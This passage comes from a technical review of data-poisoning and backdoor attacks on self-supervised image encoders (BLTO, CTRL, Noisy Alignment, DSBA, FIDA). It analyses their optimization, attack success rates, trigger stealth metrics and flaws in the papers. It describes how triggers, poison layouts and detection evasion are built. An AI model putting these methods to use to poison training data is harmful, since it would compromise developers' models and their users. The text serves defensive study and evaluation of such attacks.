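| $g_\psi$ | The generator, a network with weights $\psi$ that turns a picture into its triggered version |
| $x_r$ | A reference image, which is a clean picture of the target class |
| $\mathcal{T}$, $t_1$, $t_2$ | The set of augmentations, and two random draws from it |
| $f_\theta$ | The surrogate encoder, with weights $\theta$ |
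| $S$ | The similarity of two embeddings |
| $\mathcal{D}_b$ | The poisoned dataset, made up of $\mathcal{D}$ and the triggered reference images $g_\psi(x_r)$ |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$ | The surrogate's ordinary SSL loss |
| $\theta'$ | The candidate weights that the inner problem compares |

If the target class is trucks, the inner problem is ordinary pretraining on a dataset in which some truck images contain the trigger. The outer problem simulates the later attack by adding the trigger to an image of a cat, augmenting the result, and comparing its embedding with that of an augmented clean truck image. Neither problem uses labels or a classifier.

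When $S$ is cosine similarity, the average over reference images is $u^{\mathsf T}\bar v$, where $u$ is the embedding of the triggered cat, scaled to length one, and $\bar v$ is the average of the trucks' embeddings, each scaled the same way. This is largest when $u$ points in the direction of $\bar v$, so the generator has to move every picture's embedding toward the center of the target class rather than toward any one truck. If the trucks' embeddings have an average similarity of 0.64 to one another, $\bar v$ has a length of 0.8, and no trigger can raise the objective above 0.8.

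The generator could reach this goal by replacing the cat with a truck. To prevent that, Sun and colleagues limit how far it can change any pixel value, with a perturbation budget of $\epsilon = 8/255$. A color value of 100 on the 0–255 scale must therefore stay between 92 and 108. If the generator raises it to 120, the projection step cuts it back to 108. No term in the objective favors a faint trigger, so the generator can use the whole budget at every pixel.

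The attacker also needs reference images. For CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues took 500 random trucks from the training set as references and used the other 49,500 pictures as $\mathcal{D}$. For CIFAR-100, they took all 500 apples. For ImageNet-100, they took 1,300 pictures of the nautilus, probably also the entire class, since the set has 130,000 pictures in 100 classes. Their threat model assumes that the attacker collects references from public sources and doesn't know what data the victim has. In the main experiments, however, the attacker optimizes the trigger on the same pictures that the victim later trains on. They tested victims with different data separately.

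### The alternating algorithm

The published algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Add the current trigger to the reference images and mix them with the clean pictures to form $\mathcal{D}_b$.
2. Train the surrogate on $\mathcal{D}_b$ for $K$ steps, each of which lowers the SSL loss: $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_i \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}(x;\theta_k)$.
3. Hold the surrogate fixed and adjust the generator for $J$ steps, using clean pictures from $\mathcal{D}$ and freshly drawn augmentations.

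Here $\eta_i$ is the surrogate's step size, and $\eta_o$ below is the generator's. After $N$ rounds the attacker discards the surrogate and keeps the generator, which makes the poisoned images and, later, the triggered images that the attacker feeds to the deployed classifier.

Step 3 passes gradients back through the augmentations, which include blur. If a random crop removes the part of the picture that carries the trigger, that part contributes nothing to the similarity, so the gradient does not train the generator to strengthen it. Over many draws, this favors features that usually survive the augmentations.

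The update that Sun and colleagues print for step 3 is

$$\psi_{j+1} = \psi_j - \eta_o \nabla_\psi S\big(f_{\theta_K}(t_1(g_{\psi_j}(x))),\; f_{\theta_K}(t_2(x_r))\big).$$

The minus sign conflicts with the objective, because subtracting the gradient of a similarity lowers the similarity, which would move triggered cats away from trucks. The paper's formula for the SimSiam loss already has a minus sign in front of $S$, so $S$ must be an ordinary similarity there, not the negative similarity used in much SimSiam code, and the update needs a plus sign. Dai, Gao and colleagues also describe the outer step as a maximization in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026). The error is probably only in the printed algorithm, since a generator trained to avoid the target class would be unlikely to produce the high success rates that both groups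 report.

Sun and colleagues also restart the surrogate from new random weights at regular intervals, to keep the search from getting stuck in a local optimum. The restarts may also help the poisons work on the victim's encoder, which will start from its own random weights and which they have to affect from early in training until the end. A generator trained against only one surrogate could exploit peculiarities of that network, whereas restarts train it against several surrogates at different stages of training. Sun and colleagues don't report results without restarts, so the size of either benefit is unknown.

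### What the outer step leaves out

Step 3 treats the surrogate as fixed, in the same way that the bakers treated each other's prices as fixed. Let $F(\psi,\theta)$ be the average similarity in the objective, and let $\theta^*(\psi)$ be the weights that training would produce with trigger $\psi$. The full effect of a small change in the trigger is

$$\frac{d}{d\psi}F\big(\psi,\theta^*(\psi)\big) = \underbrace{\frac{\partial F}{\partial \psi}}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{\Big(\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \psi}\Big)^{\mathsf T}\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{effect through training}}$$

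The direct effect is the change in similarity when the encoder stays the same. The effect through training comes from the different encoder that the new poisons would produce. BLTO calculates only the direct effect. In the bakers' example, the direct effect of a higher price is zero when both charge 6, so the first baker stops there. But the effect through her rival's response is still 3, so she would earn more by raising her price further.

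An exact calculation would be very expensive. Under standard smoothness conditions, the response of the trained weights is

$$\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \psi} = -\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}\mathcal{L}\big)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\theta\psi}\mathcal{L},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the SSL loss on the poisoned data. ResNet-18, the network that Sun and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, has about 11 million weights, so the matrix to invert has more than $10^{14}$ entries. An attacker could approximate the effect by differentiating through a few training steps, but BLTO doesn't do this. Its inner problem is approximate as well, because $K$ training steps don't bring the surrogate to the lowest possible loss.

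BLTO directly optimizes the ability of a faint change to fool an existing encoder, as an ordinary adversarial attack does. Poisoning still influences the search, because the surrogate trains on new poisons in every round and the generator then adapts to the updated surrogate. But no step optimizes the poisons to make the next encoder easier to fool.

### Results at a 1% poisoning rate

In the main experiments, the attacker trained the surrogate encoder with SimSiam, and the victim trained with SimCLR, BYOL or SimSiam. The target classes were truck, apple and nautilus. Sun and colleagues ran CTRL with the same training code for comparison.

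| Dataset | Attack | ASR with SimCLR | ASR with BYOL | ASR with SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BLTO | 91.27% | 94.78% | 84.63% |
| | CTRL | 32.18% | 23.88% | 34.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | BLTO | 90.38% | 92.13% | 86.21% |
| | CTRL | 53.49% | 85.67% | 64.98% |
| ImageNet-100 | BLTO | 96.45% | 99.82% | 98.58% |
| | CTRL | 46.58% | 43.16% | 35.62% |

BLTO keeps clean accuracy within about 1.1 points of that of encoders without a backdoor. These results are strong, but they cover only one target class per dataset. Saha and colleagues' patch attack was more than ten times as effective for some classes as for others, so a single class may not be typical.

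The default classifier was a nearest-neighbor vote rather than a linear probe. It gives a picture the most common label among the labeled embeddings closest to it. The labeled pictures were the whole clean training set, including the unaltered originals of the poisoned pictures, so the victim had far more labels than the 1% or 10% that Saha and colleagues used.

Dai and colleagues independently tested BLTO and five other poisoning attacks in 2026. They trained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 for 600 epochs, with a 1% poisoning rate and trucks as the target. BLTO's ASR ranged from 90.8% with SimCLR to 92.8% with BYOL, with SimSiam and MoCo v2 in between. On ImageNet-100, the ASR was about ten points lower than on CIFAR-10, whereas Sun and colleagues had found it to be higher. The ImageNet-100 ASR also fluctuated considerably during training, so the final figure depends partly on when training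 stops.

The same test casts doubt on Sun and colleagues' claim that fixed triggers are inherently weak in SSL. On CIFAR-10, CTRL reached 97.9% with SimCLR and 93.2% with SimSiam, higher than BLTO's results. It reached about 66% with BYOL and only chance level with MoCo v2, whose standard recipe includes blur. Sun and colleagues had attributed CTRL's poor results in their own experiments to their more accurate encoders. Dai and colleagues' results fit that explanation, because their encoders were mostly about 80% accurate on clean images, like those in CTRL's original experiments. BLTO did well with both more and less accurate encoders, so its advantage over CTRL on CIFAR-10 is mainly that it works more reliably. Its advantage is much larger on ImageNet-100, where CTRL fell to about chance level in Dai and colleagues' test.

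### Removing half of the method

Sun and colleagues removed the inner and outer problems in turn and attacked CIFAR-10 again.

| Version | ASR with SimCLR | ASR with BYOL | ASR with SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.27% | 97.17% | 84.63% |
| No inner problem | 71.98% | 60.13% | 17.44% |
| No outer problem | 12.84% | 11.97% | 12.01% |

The full method's ASR with BYOL is 97.17% here but 94.78% in the main results, although the other two figures match exactly. Sun and colleagues don't explain the difference, which could come from a separate run or a copying error. The difference is small compared with the effects of removing either part.

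Without the outer problem, the generator keeps its starting weights and adds an arbitrary faint change to each picture. The ASR is then close to the chance level of 10%, so 500 poisons and a budget of 8/255 are not enough for an attack unless the trigger is well chosen.

The result without the inner problem is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues say only that this version uses outer optimization alone. If they dropped step 2 and changed nothing else, the generator trained against a surrogate that still had its random starting weights. The improvement from 17% to 85% with SimSiam would then show that a trained surrogate is better than an untrained one, but not that the surrogate has to train on poisoned images. The ablation doesn't include a surrogate trained only on clean images. If a generator trained against one did as well as BLTO, the bi-level design would be unnecessary.

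### A trigger that changes with the picture

A CTRL trigger is the same pair of waves in every picture, but BLTO's generator computes a different change for each. In Sun and colleagues' example from the nautilus attack, the change covers the whole picture and contains tentacle-like shapes. They conclude that the trigger carries global, meaningful features, and they give three reasons why this helps. A pattern that covers the picture is hard to crop out or blur away. Features like those of the target class bring triggered pictures closer to that class. Because the pattern varies, uniformity should penalize the poisoned pictures less.

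The first reason fits the blur test, although a pattern can cover a whole picture without having any meaning, as CTRL's does. The evidence for the second is weak because it rests on one picture. Sun and colleagues write that the tentacle-like pattern resembles the original image, but a nautilus has tentacles too, so it's unclear whether the features come from the picture or from the target. They also say that adding the trigger to target-class pictures during the outer step strengthens the cluster. That can't happen with CIFAR-100, because the outer step draws its pictures from $\mathcal{D}$ and all the apples are in the reference set.

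The third reason is wrong because uniformity acts on embeddings, not pixels. If two poisoned images have nearly the same embedding, the loss pushes them apart however different their triggers look. Dai and colleagues found that triggered images form a dense group in the embedding space, whatever their original class, so variation in the pixels evidently doesn't keep the embeddings apart.

An attacker could easily test whether the variation matters by computing the trigger for one picture, adding it to many others and measuring the ASR. If the ASR stayed high, a single fixed pattern would be enough. Sun and colleagues compared BLTO with Narcissus, a supervised attack that uses one optimized pattern for all pictures, but the methods differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the variation.

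### Backdoor or adversarial perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a picture that makes an already trained model misclassify it. The attacker doesn't need to touch the training data, whereas a backdoor depends on something the attacker did before or during training. A perturbation is transferable if the attacker can compute it on one model and use it successfully on another. BLTO's generator looks like a method for making transferable perturbations, and Sun and colleagues took its code from TTP, a project on transferable targeted perturbations.

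The resemblance extends to the mathematics. The usual way to compute a targeted perturbation, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x^t}\mathcal{L}(f(x^t),y)\big).$$

Here $f$ is a fixed classifier, $y$ is the class the attacker wants, $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps the result within the perturbation budget. BLTO's outer step also holds the network fixed, moves the picture toward a target and enforces a budget. But it adjusts a generator's weights instead of individual pixels, and it measures closeness between embeddings instead of a classifier's loss.

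A pattern that varies between images can still be a trigger. The attacker's secret is then the generator rather than a fixed pattern, as with ISSBA in supervised learning. The important question is whether the attack needs the poisoned images. A researcher can test this by using the same generator against two encoders that differ only in whether they were trained on those images. The difference between the two success rates is the part that poisoning caused.

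Sun and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 10% on clean encoders, but they don't say which trigger they used. If it was BLTO's, poisoning accounts for most of the attack's success. If BLTO's generator instead reached 80% on a clean encoder, for example, poisoning would account for only about 15 points of the 94.78% with BYOL, and the attack would still succeed about 80% of the time even if a developer found and deleted every poisoned image.

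Sun and colleagues also found that BLTO's ASR rises with the poisoning rate when the victim uses BYOL on CIFAR-10. The poisoning rate should not affect a purely adversarial perturbation, so this is evidence that the poisons contribute to the attack. The evidence would be stronger if the same generator was used at every poisoning rate, but the paper doesn't specify whether it was. The researchers varied the poisoning rate only on CIFAR-10, so the test doesn't show how much the poisons matter on ImageNet-100, where BLTO's reported ASR is highest.

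A trigger can also be both an adversarial perturbation and a learned backdoor trigger. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) designed such triggers for supervised learning in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*. They call a trigger positive if it already moves a picture toward the target class in a clean classifier, neutral if it has no effect, and negative if it moves the picture away. A checkerboard in the corner is neutral, as was Saha and colleagues' patch, which caused hardly any errors in encoders without a backdoor. Huang and colleagues trained a clean classifier, used PGD to compute positive triggers for individual pictures and put the results into the training data. They report that when the attacker can't see the victim's model, such perturbations have a low success rate without poisoning and a much higher one with it. The attacker still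 knows the victim's architecture and has the clean dataset.

*Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) introduced generated triggers that partly succeed before the model is backdoored and work better afterward. By these standards, a BLTO trigger that fools a clean encoder still counts as a backdoor trigger. But an attack paper should report how well the trigger works without poisons, because otherwise readers will credit the poisoning with all of the attack's success.

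Studying only the poisoned encoder can't show whether a trigger works through a backdoor or as a transferable perturbation. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that targeted PGD on backdoored models often moved pictures into the backdoor's target class. A picture of a cat classified as a dog in this way may have reached the region that the trigger created during training, or it may have acquired features of dogs, and the label would be the same in both cases. Similarly, either a backdoor or a transferable perturbation would explain why triggered pictures overlap with trucks in Sun and colleagues' plot of embeddings.

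The distinction matters for Dai and colleagues' proposal to use such poisons as a watermark. A dataset's owner would add them before publishing it and later check whether a suspect model reacts to the trigger. If the trigger also works on encoders that never saw the dataset, the owner could accuse an innocent developer.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Noisy Alignment (2025), the later composite-picture attack by Chen, Gui and colleagues, optimizes the layout of its poisons instead of the trigger. In Dai and colleagues' test, its ASR was above 88% with all four SSL methods on CIFAR-10. It was more successful than BLTO on ImageNet-100, where its ASR was close to 100% with three of the methods and about 85% with MoCo v2. However, its poisons are easier to recognize because each contains two unrelated pictures side by side.

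Several newer attacks optimize a hidden trigger but also let the attacker change the encoder. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) introduced BadVision, which targets the image encoders of models that answer questions about pictures. The attacker optimizes the trigger while fine-tuning the encoder, then freezes the trigger and uses it to implant the backdoor. BadVision deliberately uses the trigger's adversarial effect because the closer the trigger alone brings a picture to the target embedding, the less the encoder's weights have to change, and smaller changes are harder to detect.

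*DSBA* (2026) also alternates between a generator and an encoder, but its attacker provides the pretrained model and controls the whole pretraining process. Its encoder loss pulls triggered pictures toward the target, keeps the embeddings of clean pictures close to those of a clean encoder, and makes the two groups statistically similar. Both of its optimization problems therefore serve the attacker, whereas BLTO's inner problem imitates an honest developer whose loss the attacker can't change. DSBA's introduction cites BLTO's lowest result in the main experiments, 84.63% with SimSiam, as a sign that poisoning attacks with hidden triggers fall short, without mentioning how much more control DSBA requires.

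*FIDA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also tampers with the encoder, in this case one for faces. The attacker has full access to a clean pretrained encoder, a separate collection of face pictures and a few reference pictures with the target attribute. The attacker fine-tunes the encoder and passes it on. The triggers are visible but natural-looking changes, such as makeup or a different eyebrow shape. One part of the loss ties the trigger to the target, and another preserves the encoder's normal behavior.

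FIDA's main innovation is its third part, feature instability loss. Some defenses add noise to an incoming picture and flag it if the model's output stays unusually stable, because a strong trigger tends to dominate the noise. FIDA counters this by training the encoder so that noise moves the embeddings of triggered pictures a long way. A data poisoner can't add such a term to the victim's loss, so FIDA's results don't show that poisoned pictures alone could produce the same instability. Chen, Yin and colleagues also list Zhang and colleagues' INACTIVE among data-poisoning attacks, although its attacker retrains the encoder.

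## What invisibility means and what it costs

Papers use the word "stealthy" for at least four different properties. They apply it to FIDA's makeup trigger, which changes many of a face's pixels a great deal but leaves the face looking natural. They also apply it to CTRL's waves, which leave a picture looking almost untouched but make a few of its frequency coefficients unusually large.

Invisibility can mean that a trigger changes pixel values only slightly, which an attacker can guarantee with a perturbation budget. For BLTO, Sun and colleagues keep every value within 8/255 of the original. Invisibility can also mean that people are unlikely to notice the trigger, which is a separate property because equal changes aren't equally easy to see. People notice a faint ripple in a clear sky sooner than a stronger one in grass, and they are more sensitive to brightness than to color.

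A trigger can also be stealthy by leaving no trace in an image's statistics or frequencies. CTRL's faint waves are not stealthy in this way. The color channels of an ordinary photograph contain very little at the highest frequencies, so a program that computes the DCT could find an added coefficient of 50 that a person would miss.

The remaining property is unchanged clean accuracy, which Sun and colleagues report as "attack stealthiness". It matters to a developer who tests the finished encoder, but it is unrelated to how the poisoned images look, since Saha and colleagues' garish patch also left clean accuracy intact. The abbreviation BA is another source of confusion, because Sun and colleagues use it for accuracy on clean images, while in Noisy Alignment's results it appears to mean accuracy on triggered images, where a low value is good for the attacker.

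### Scoring the change

Papers usually support a claim of invisibility with scores that compare the triggered picture with the original. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

MSE is the average squared change in a color value. If the attacker changes every value by 8, the MSE is 64 and the PSNR is about 30.1 dB. BLTO strictly enforces its budget of 8, so none of its pictures can have a PSNR below this. Doubling every change lowers the PSNR by about 6 dB.

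PSNR takes no account of where the changes are. Turning one pixel of a black 32 × 32 picture white also gives 30.1 dB, and the white dot would be obvious. The structural similarity index (SSIM) is more sensitive to context. It compares the two pictures in small windows and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

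Here $\mu$ is a window's average value, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance of the two windows, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants. Suppose the attacker adds random noise of about 6 levels to a patch of sky with a variance of 4 and to a patch of grass with a variance of 900. With the usual constants, the sky scores 0.65 and the grass 0.98, although the PSNR is 32.6 dB for both.

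LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares what a pretrained network extracts from the two pictures:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,y)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l\odot\big(\hat\phi^{\,l}_{hw}(x)-\hat\phi^{\,l}_{hw}(y)\big)\big\|_2^2$$

The vector $\hat\phi^{\,l}_{hw}$ holds the network's normalized features at layer $l$ and position $(h,w)$, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width. The weights $w_l$ were fitted to people's judgments of which of two distorted patches looked more like the original. A lower LPIPS score means a closer match.

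The three scores can rank triggers differently. *DSBA* reports that its attack beats CTRL on PSNR (36.8 dB against 31.5 dB) and SSIM (0.992 against 0.913) but does worse on LPIPS (0.0042 against 0.0006). The paper calls CTRL's LPIPS advantage marginal, though it is a factor of seven. CTRL changes color but not brightness, and PSNR's equal weighting of the two may explain part of the disagreement.

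### Nobody asked human viewers

None of the papers that introduced CTRL, BLTO and DSBA reports a study with human viewers. Their evidence for low visibility is scores and a few example pictures. Li and colleagues write that CTRL's trigger is invisible in their pictures even at 20 times its normal strength, but in the caption to those pictures they say they magnified it 20 times to make it evident.

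Researchers could easily test whether people notice a trigger by showing them a clean picture and a triggered one side by side, asking which was altered, and checking whether they answer correctly more than half the time. A second version should show single pictures, because someone checking a scraped dataset has no original to compare against. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all measure the difference from the original, which this person can't see. A color filter may change every pixel and still pass as an ordinary photograph, while a faint but regular grid might look suspicious.

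The scores also favor attacks trained on them. DSBA's trigger generator minimizes a loss that contains SSIM, and INACTIVE's loss contains PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. CTRL's two frequencies are set by hand. A generator trained on a score should beat CTRL on it, even though viewers might not notice any difference between the two.

### What a fainter trigger costs

Within a single attack, a fainter trigger usually works less well. Sun and colleagues varied BLTO's budget $\epsilon$ against a victim using BYOL on CIFAR-10, with the poisoning rate fixed at 1%, and found that the ASR rose with the budget, though they report this only as a graph. The result makes sense because a larger budget lets the generator make every change a smaller one allows, plus others.

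With CTRL, the attacker can keep the trigger magnitude at 50 in the poisoned training images and increase it only in the test images. The table lists the attack success rates (ASRs) that Li and colleagues measured and how much the trigger changes the test images. The calculations of pixel changes and PSNR values assume an orthonormal DCT and the standard color conversion, and ignore rounding.

| Test-time magnitude | Typical change per color value | PSNR | ASR on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR |
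|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 levels | 38 dB | 36% in one test, 67.3% in another |
| 100 (default) | 6.4 levels | 32 dB | 85.3% in one test, 86.3% in another |
| 250 | 15.9 levels | 24 dB | 99% |

The 32 dB calculated for the default setting is close to the 31.5 dB in *DSBA* and the 32.4 dB that Zhang and colleagues measured.

CTRL gets its headline ASR of 99% with a test-time trigger five times the magnitude of the one in its poisons. At that magnitude, the blue channel can change by about 47 levels, nearly six times BLTO's limit. CTRL's abstract calls only the poisons "indistinguishable", which is fair, but a reader could easily assume that the trigger is just as faint in the test images.

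With the trigger kept as faint in the test images as in the poisoned ones, the attacker loses 63 points in one test at magnitude 50 and about 32 in the other, so the size of the loss is hard to tell.

A stronger trigger in the poisoned images is not always better, since the ASR eventually fell to zero when Li and colleagues raised both magnitudes together. An attacker may therefore lose little by using faint poisons. A developer who inspects the pretraining data would see only the faint trigger, and the attacker can use the strong one later on the deployed classifier.

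### A large budget doesn't make up for a poor trigger

Strength and visibility are less closely linked when the attacks differ in design. Sun and colleagues gave Narcissus, the attack from supervised learning, a budget of 32/255, which is four times BLTO's and allows a PSNR as low as 18 dB.

| Attack | Budget | ASR with SimCLR | ASR with BYOL | ASR with SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 32/255 | 73.01% | 58.64% | 3.48% |
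| BLTO | 8/255 | 91.27% | 94.78% | 84.63% |

The BLTO figures are for CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues don't name the dataset for Narcissus, but its clean accuracy of 88% to 90% fits CIFAR-10 too. If that is the dataset, the 3.48% with SimSiam is below the chance level of 10%, so Narcissus must have changed the embeddings a great deal in the wrong direction, pushing most target-class pictures out of their own class.

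The comparison doesn't show that faintness is free, because the two attacks differ in much more than their budgets.

### Noisy Alignment gives up on hidden poisons

Noisy Alignment, which Chen, Gui and colleagues published in August 2025, does not disguise its composite poisoned images. Anyone who opened one would see two separate scenes, one with a colored patch in the middle. The attacker still only poisons data, but needs a small set of unrelated images as well as the usual images of the target class.

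The design imitates tampering attacks such as BadEncoder, whose loss pulls the embedding $v$ of a triggered panda toward the embedding $u$ of a clean Rottweiler. Chen, Gui and colleagues scale $u$ to length one and split $v$ into a part along $u$ and a remainder $r$ perpendicular to it:

$$v = a\,u + r, \qquad \cos(v,u) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+\|r\|^2}}$$

The remainder $r$ contains what the encoder recorded about the panda and the trees behind it. If $a$ is 0.6 and $r$ has a length of 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Shrinking $r$ to a length of 0.3 raises the similarity to 0.89 without changing $a$. Chen, Gui and colleagues call this noise compression, and argue that earlier poisoning attacks strengthen $a$ but do not shrink $r$. Under those attacks, a panda image with the trigger keeps so many panda features that the classifier still labels it a panda.

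Raising $a$ and shrinking $r$ are not really separate goals in the algebra, because cosine similarity depends only on the ratio of $\|r\|$ to $a$, and the two changes are equivalent once $v$ also has length one. The argument is more convincing as a point about which images the encoder trains on. In the older attacks, the trigger appears only on Rottweilers, so training never requires the encoder to ignore a panda. Noisy Alignment pairs panda images containing the trigger with Rottweiler images, and the encoder can match such a pair only by ignoring the panda.

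To test the idea, Chen, Gui and colleagues first inserted pairs of this kind directly into the training batches and kept the ordinary contrastive loss. On ImageNet-100, the ASR was between 96.1% and 98.5% with four SSL methods, about the same as BadEncoder's. The embeddings of triggered pictures also collapsed onto fewer directions, as predicted. An attacker who can get the right pairs to the encoder therefore doesn't need a special loss.

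### Arranging the two pictures

A poisoner can't insert pairs, but random cropping can produce them from a composite picture. For square crops of width $s$, Chen, Gui and colleagues maximize

$$p_{\text{joint}} = \frac{1}{S-e}\int_{e}^{S} p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,p_3(s)\,ds$$

where $e$ is the width of the trigger and $S$ the width of the largest crop. The factors are the probabilities that the first crop contains the trigger and stays inside the unrelated picture ($p_1$), that the second stays inside the target-class picture ($p_2$), and that the two don't overlap ($p_3$). With the trigger centered, the best layout puts two pictures of equal size next to each other with no gap or border.

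Suppose both pictures are 100 pixels wide, the trigger is 20, and the crops are 70. The composite is 200 pixels wide, so a crop can start anywhere in a 130-pixel range, and it lies entirely inside a given picture for 30 pixels of that range. Every such crop of the unrelated picture contains the centered trigger. The probability that the first crop lies inside the unrelated picture and the second inside the other is $(30/130)^2$, or about 5%. The crops can also land the other way around, so the total is about 11%. A gap of 20 pixels between the pictures would reduce this to 8%.

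The example doesn't need the third condition, $p_3$, because crops that stay inside separate pictures can't overlap. The proof in the paper's appendix uses a looser version of this condition and a long calculation, but the advice against leaving a gap between the pictures follows from $p_1$ and $p_2$ alone. A gap widens the composite, which gives each crop more positions that aren't fully inside its picture.

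Even with the best layout, most pairs of crops in this example are not the kind the attacker wants. The attack's success must still depend on the pairs that are, judging by a test in which Chen, Gui and colleagues made every crop cover at least 80% of the composite. Neither picture fills more than half of the composite, so no crop could fit inside a single picture. The ASR fell from 82.3% to 0.5%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 66.1% to 42.9%, so few developers would adopt this as a defense.

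### Visible and hidden triggers on ImageNet-100

Chen, Gui and colleagues compared their attack with four earlier ones on ImageNet-100, using about 650 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the data. CorruptEncoder, another visible attack, places an object of the target class and a trigger on a background image.

| Attack | Trigger | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (Saha and colleagues) | Visible | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
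| CorruptEncoder | Visible | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
| CTRL | Hidden | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| BLTO | Hidden | 45.1% | 77.6% | 31.6% | 51.0% |
| BLTO, normalized | Hidden | 34.0% | 47.1% | 23.1% | 33.8% |
| Noisy Alignment | Visible | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |

Noisy Alignment has the highest ASR with three of the four methods, but with BYOL, BLTO's ASR is about 6 points higher. The paper's claim to improve on earlier attacks by 1.2 to 45.9 points holds only after normalization, which adjusts BLTO's ASR to account for its success against encoders trained without poisoned data.

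Chen, Gui and colleagues don't give the formula for this correction, but their CIFAR-10 figures are consistent with simple subtraction. BLTO's trigger has an ASR of 80% to 90% on clean encoders, and the correction lowers BLTO's ASR from about 99% to between 9% and 18%. If they also subtracted on ImageNet-100, the trigger's ASR on clean encoders there was between 8.5% and 30.5%. Poisoning would then account for most of BLTO's success on ImageNet-100, but only a small part of it on CIFAR-10.

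Hidden triggers seem to weaken attacks on ImageNet-100. CTRL hardly works at all, and even the simple patch beats BLTO with MoCo v2 and SimSiam. On CIFAR-10, however, BLTO reached at least 98.7% with every method, while Noisy Alignment reached between 72.6% and 85.6%. When the victim left out blur, CTRL did better than the patch with BYOL and SimCLR, about as well with SimSiam, and worse with MoCo v2. The CIFAR-10 attacks may have used many more poisons than the stated rate implies. Chen, Gui and colleagues report a rate of 0.5% and about 2,500 poisons, but 2,500 is 5% of CIFAR-10's training set and half of a class.

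These figures also depend on when training stops. CorruptEncoder reached an ASR of 60% to 80% with MoCo v2 and BYOL in the first 50 to 100 passes through the data, but its ASR often fell after that. Chen, Gui and colleagues measured every attack at the end of training, which is reasonable but puts CorruptEncoder at a disadvantage.

In one of their smaller tests, they replaced the colored patch with a blended trigger, a pattern mixed faintly into the picture. They kept the composite layout, so the two-part poisons were as easy to see as before. The ASR rose from 82.3% to 88.2%, so making the trigger less visible did not weaken this attack. Combining a faint trigger with visible poisons could be useful to an attacker if nobody checks the pretraining data but somebody might look at the pictures that reach the classifier.

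Noisy Alignment still had an ASR above 50% when the poisoning rate was lowered to 0.2%. When it targeted four classes at once, each with its own patch and poisons, its ASR averaged 92.7% with SimSiam.

### Attackers who train the encoder

DSBA, published in March 2026, uses a hidden trigger and achieves an attack success rate between 93.1% and 99.7% on nine pairs of pretraining and test datasets. Because the attacker pretrains and supplies the encoder, victims are at risk only if they use an encoder from an untrustworthy source.

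Two of the losses that train DSBA's trigger generator concern stealth. For a picture $x$ and a trigger $\delta$, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ste}} = \alpha\big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x+\delta)\big)+\beta\|\delta\|_2^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \lambda_{1}\max(0,\|\delta\|_\infty-\epsilon)+\lambda_{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(\delta)+\lambda_{3}\|\mathrm{FFT}(\delta)\|_1$$

The first loss keeps the picture's structure and penalizes large changes. In the second, $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value, and TV (total variation) penalizes abrupt changes between neighboring pixels. FFT is the Fourier transform, which, like the DCT, rewrites a picture as a sum of waves. The encoder's objective also includes a perceptual loss similar to LPIPS. *DSBA* reports the results of removing each of these losses.

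| Version | ASR | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | 99.67% | 36.8 dB | 0.992 | 0.004 |
| No perceptual loss | 99.65% | 25.2 dB | 0.506 | 0.083 |
| No $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ste}}$ | 99.62% | 22.4 dB | 0.292 | 0.030 |
| No $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$ | 99.53% | 20.1 dB | 0.612 | 0.018 |

Making the trigger more visible didn't raise the ASR, so keeping it faint doesn't seem to have weakened this attack. But the ASR was already 99.67%, which left almost no room for improvement, and one of the pairs with an ASR near 93% would have been a better test. INACTIVE, whose attacker also retrains the encoder, combined faint triggers with an ASR near 99%. An attacker who can adjust the encoder to respond to a faint pattern has less need to use a strong one.

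The ranking in the table also depends on which score is used. Of the three versions with a missing loss, the one without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$ has the worst PSNR but the best SSIM and LPIPS.

The row for the perceptual loss shows a large drop in SSIM when the loss is removed, which is hard to explain from the published algorithm. The step that uses this loss updates only the encoder, but the loss compares the clean and triggered pictures through a separate, fixed network. Changing the encoder can't change the value of the loss, so removing the loss should hardly affect how the trigger looks. The drop suggests that the code differs from the published algorithm.

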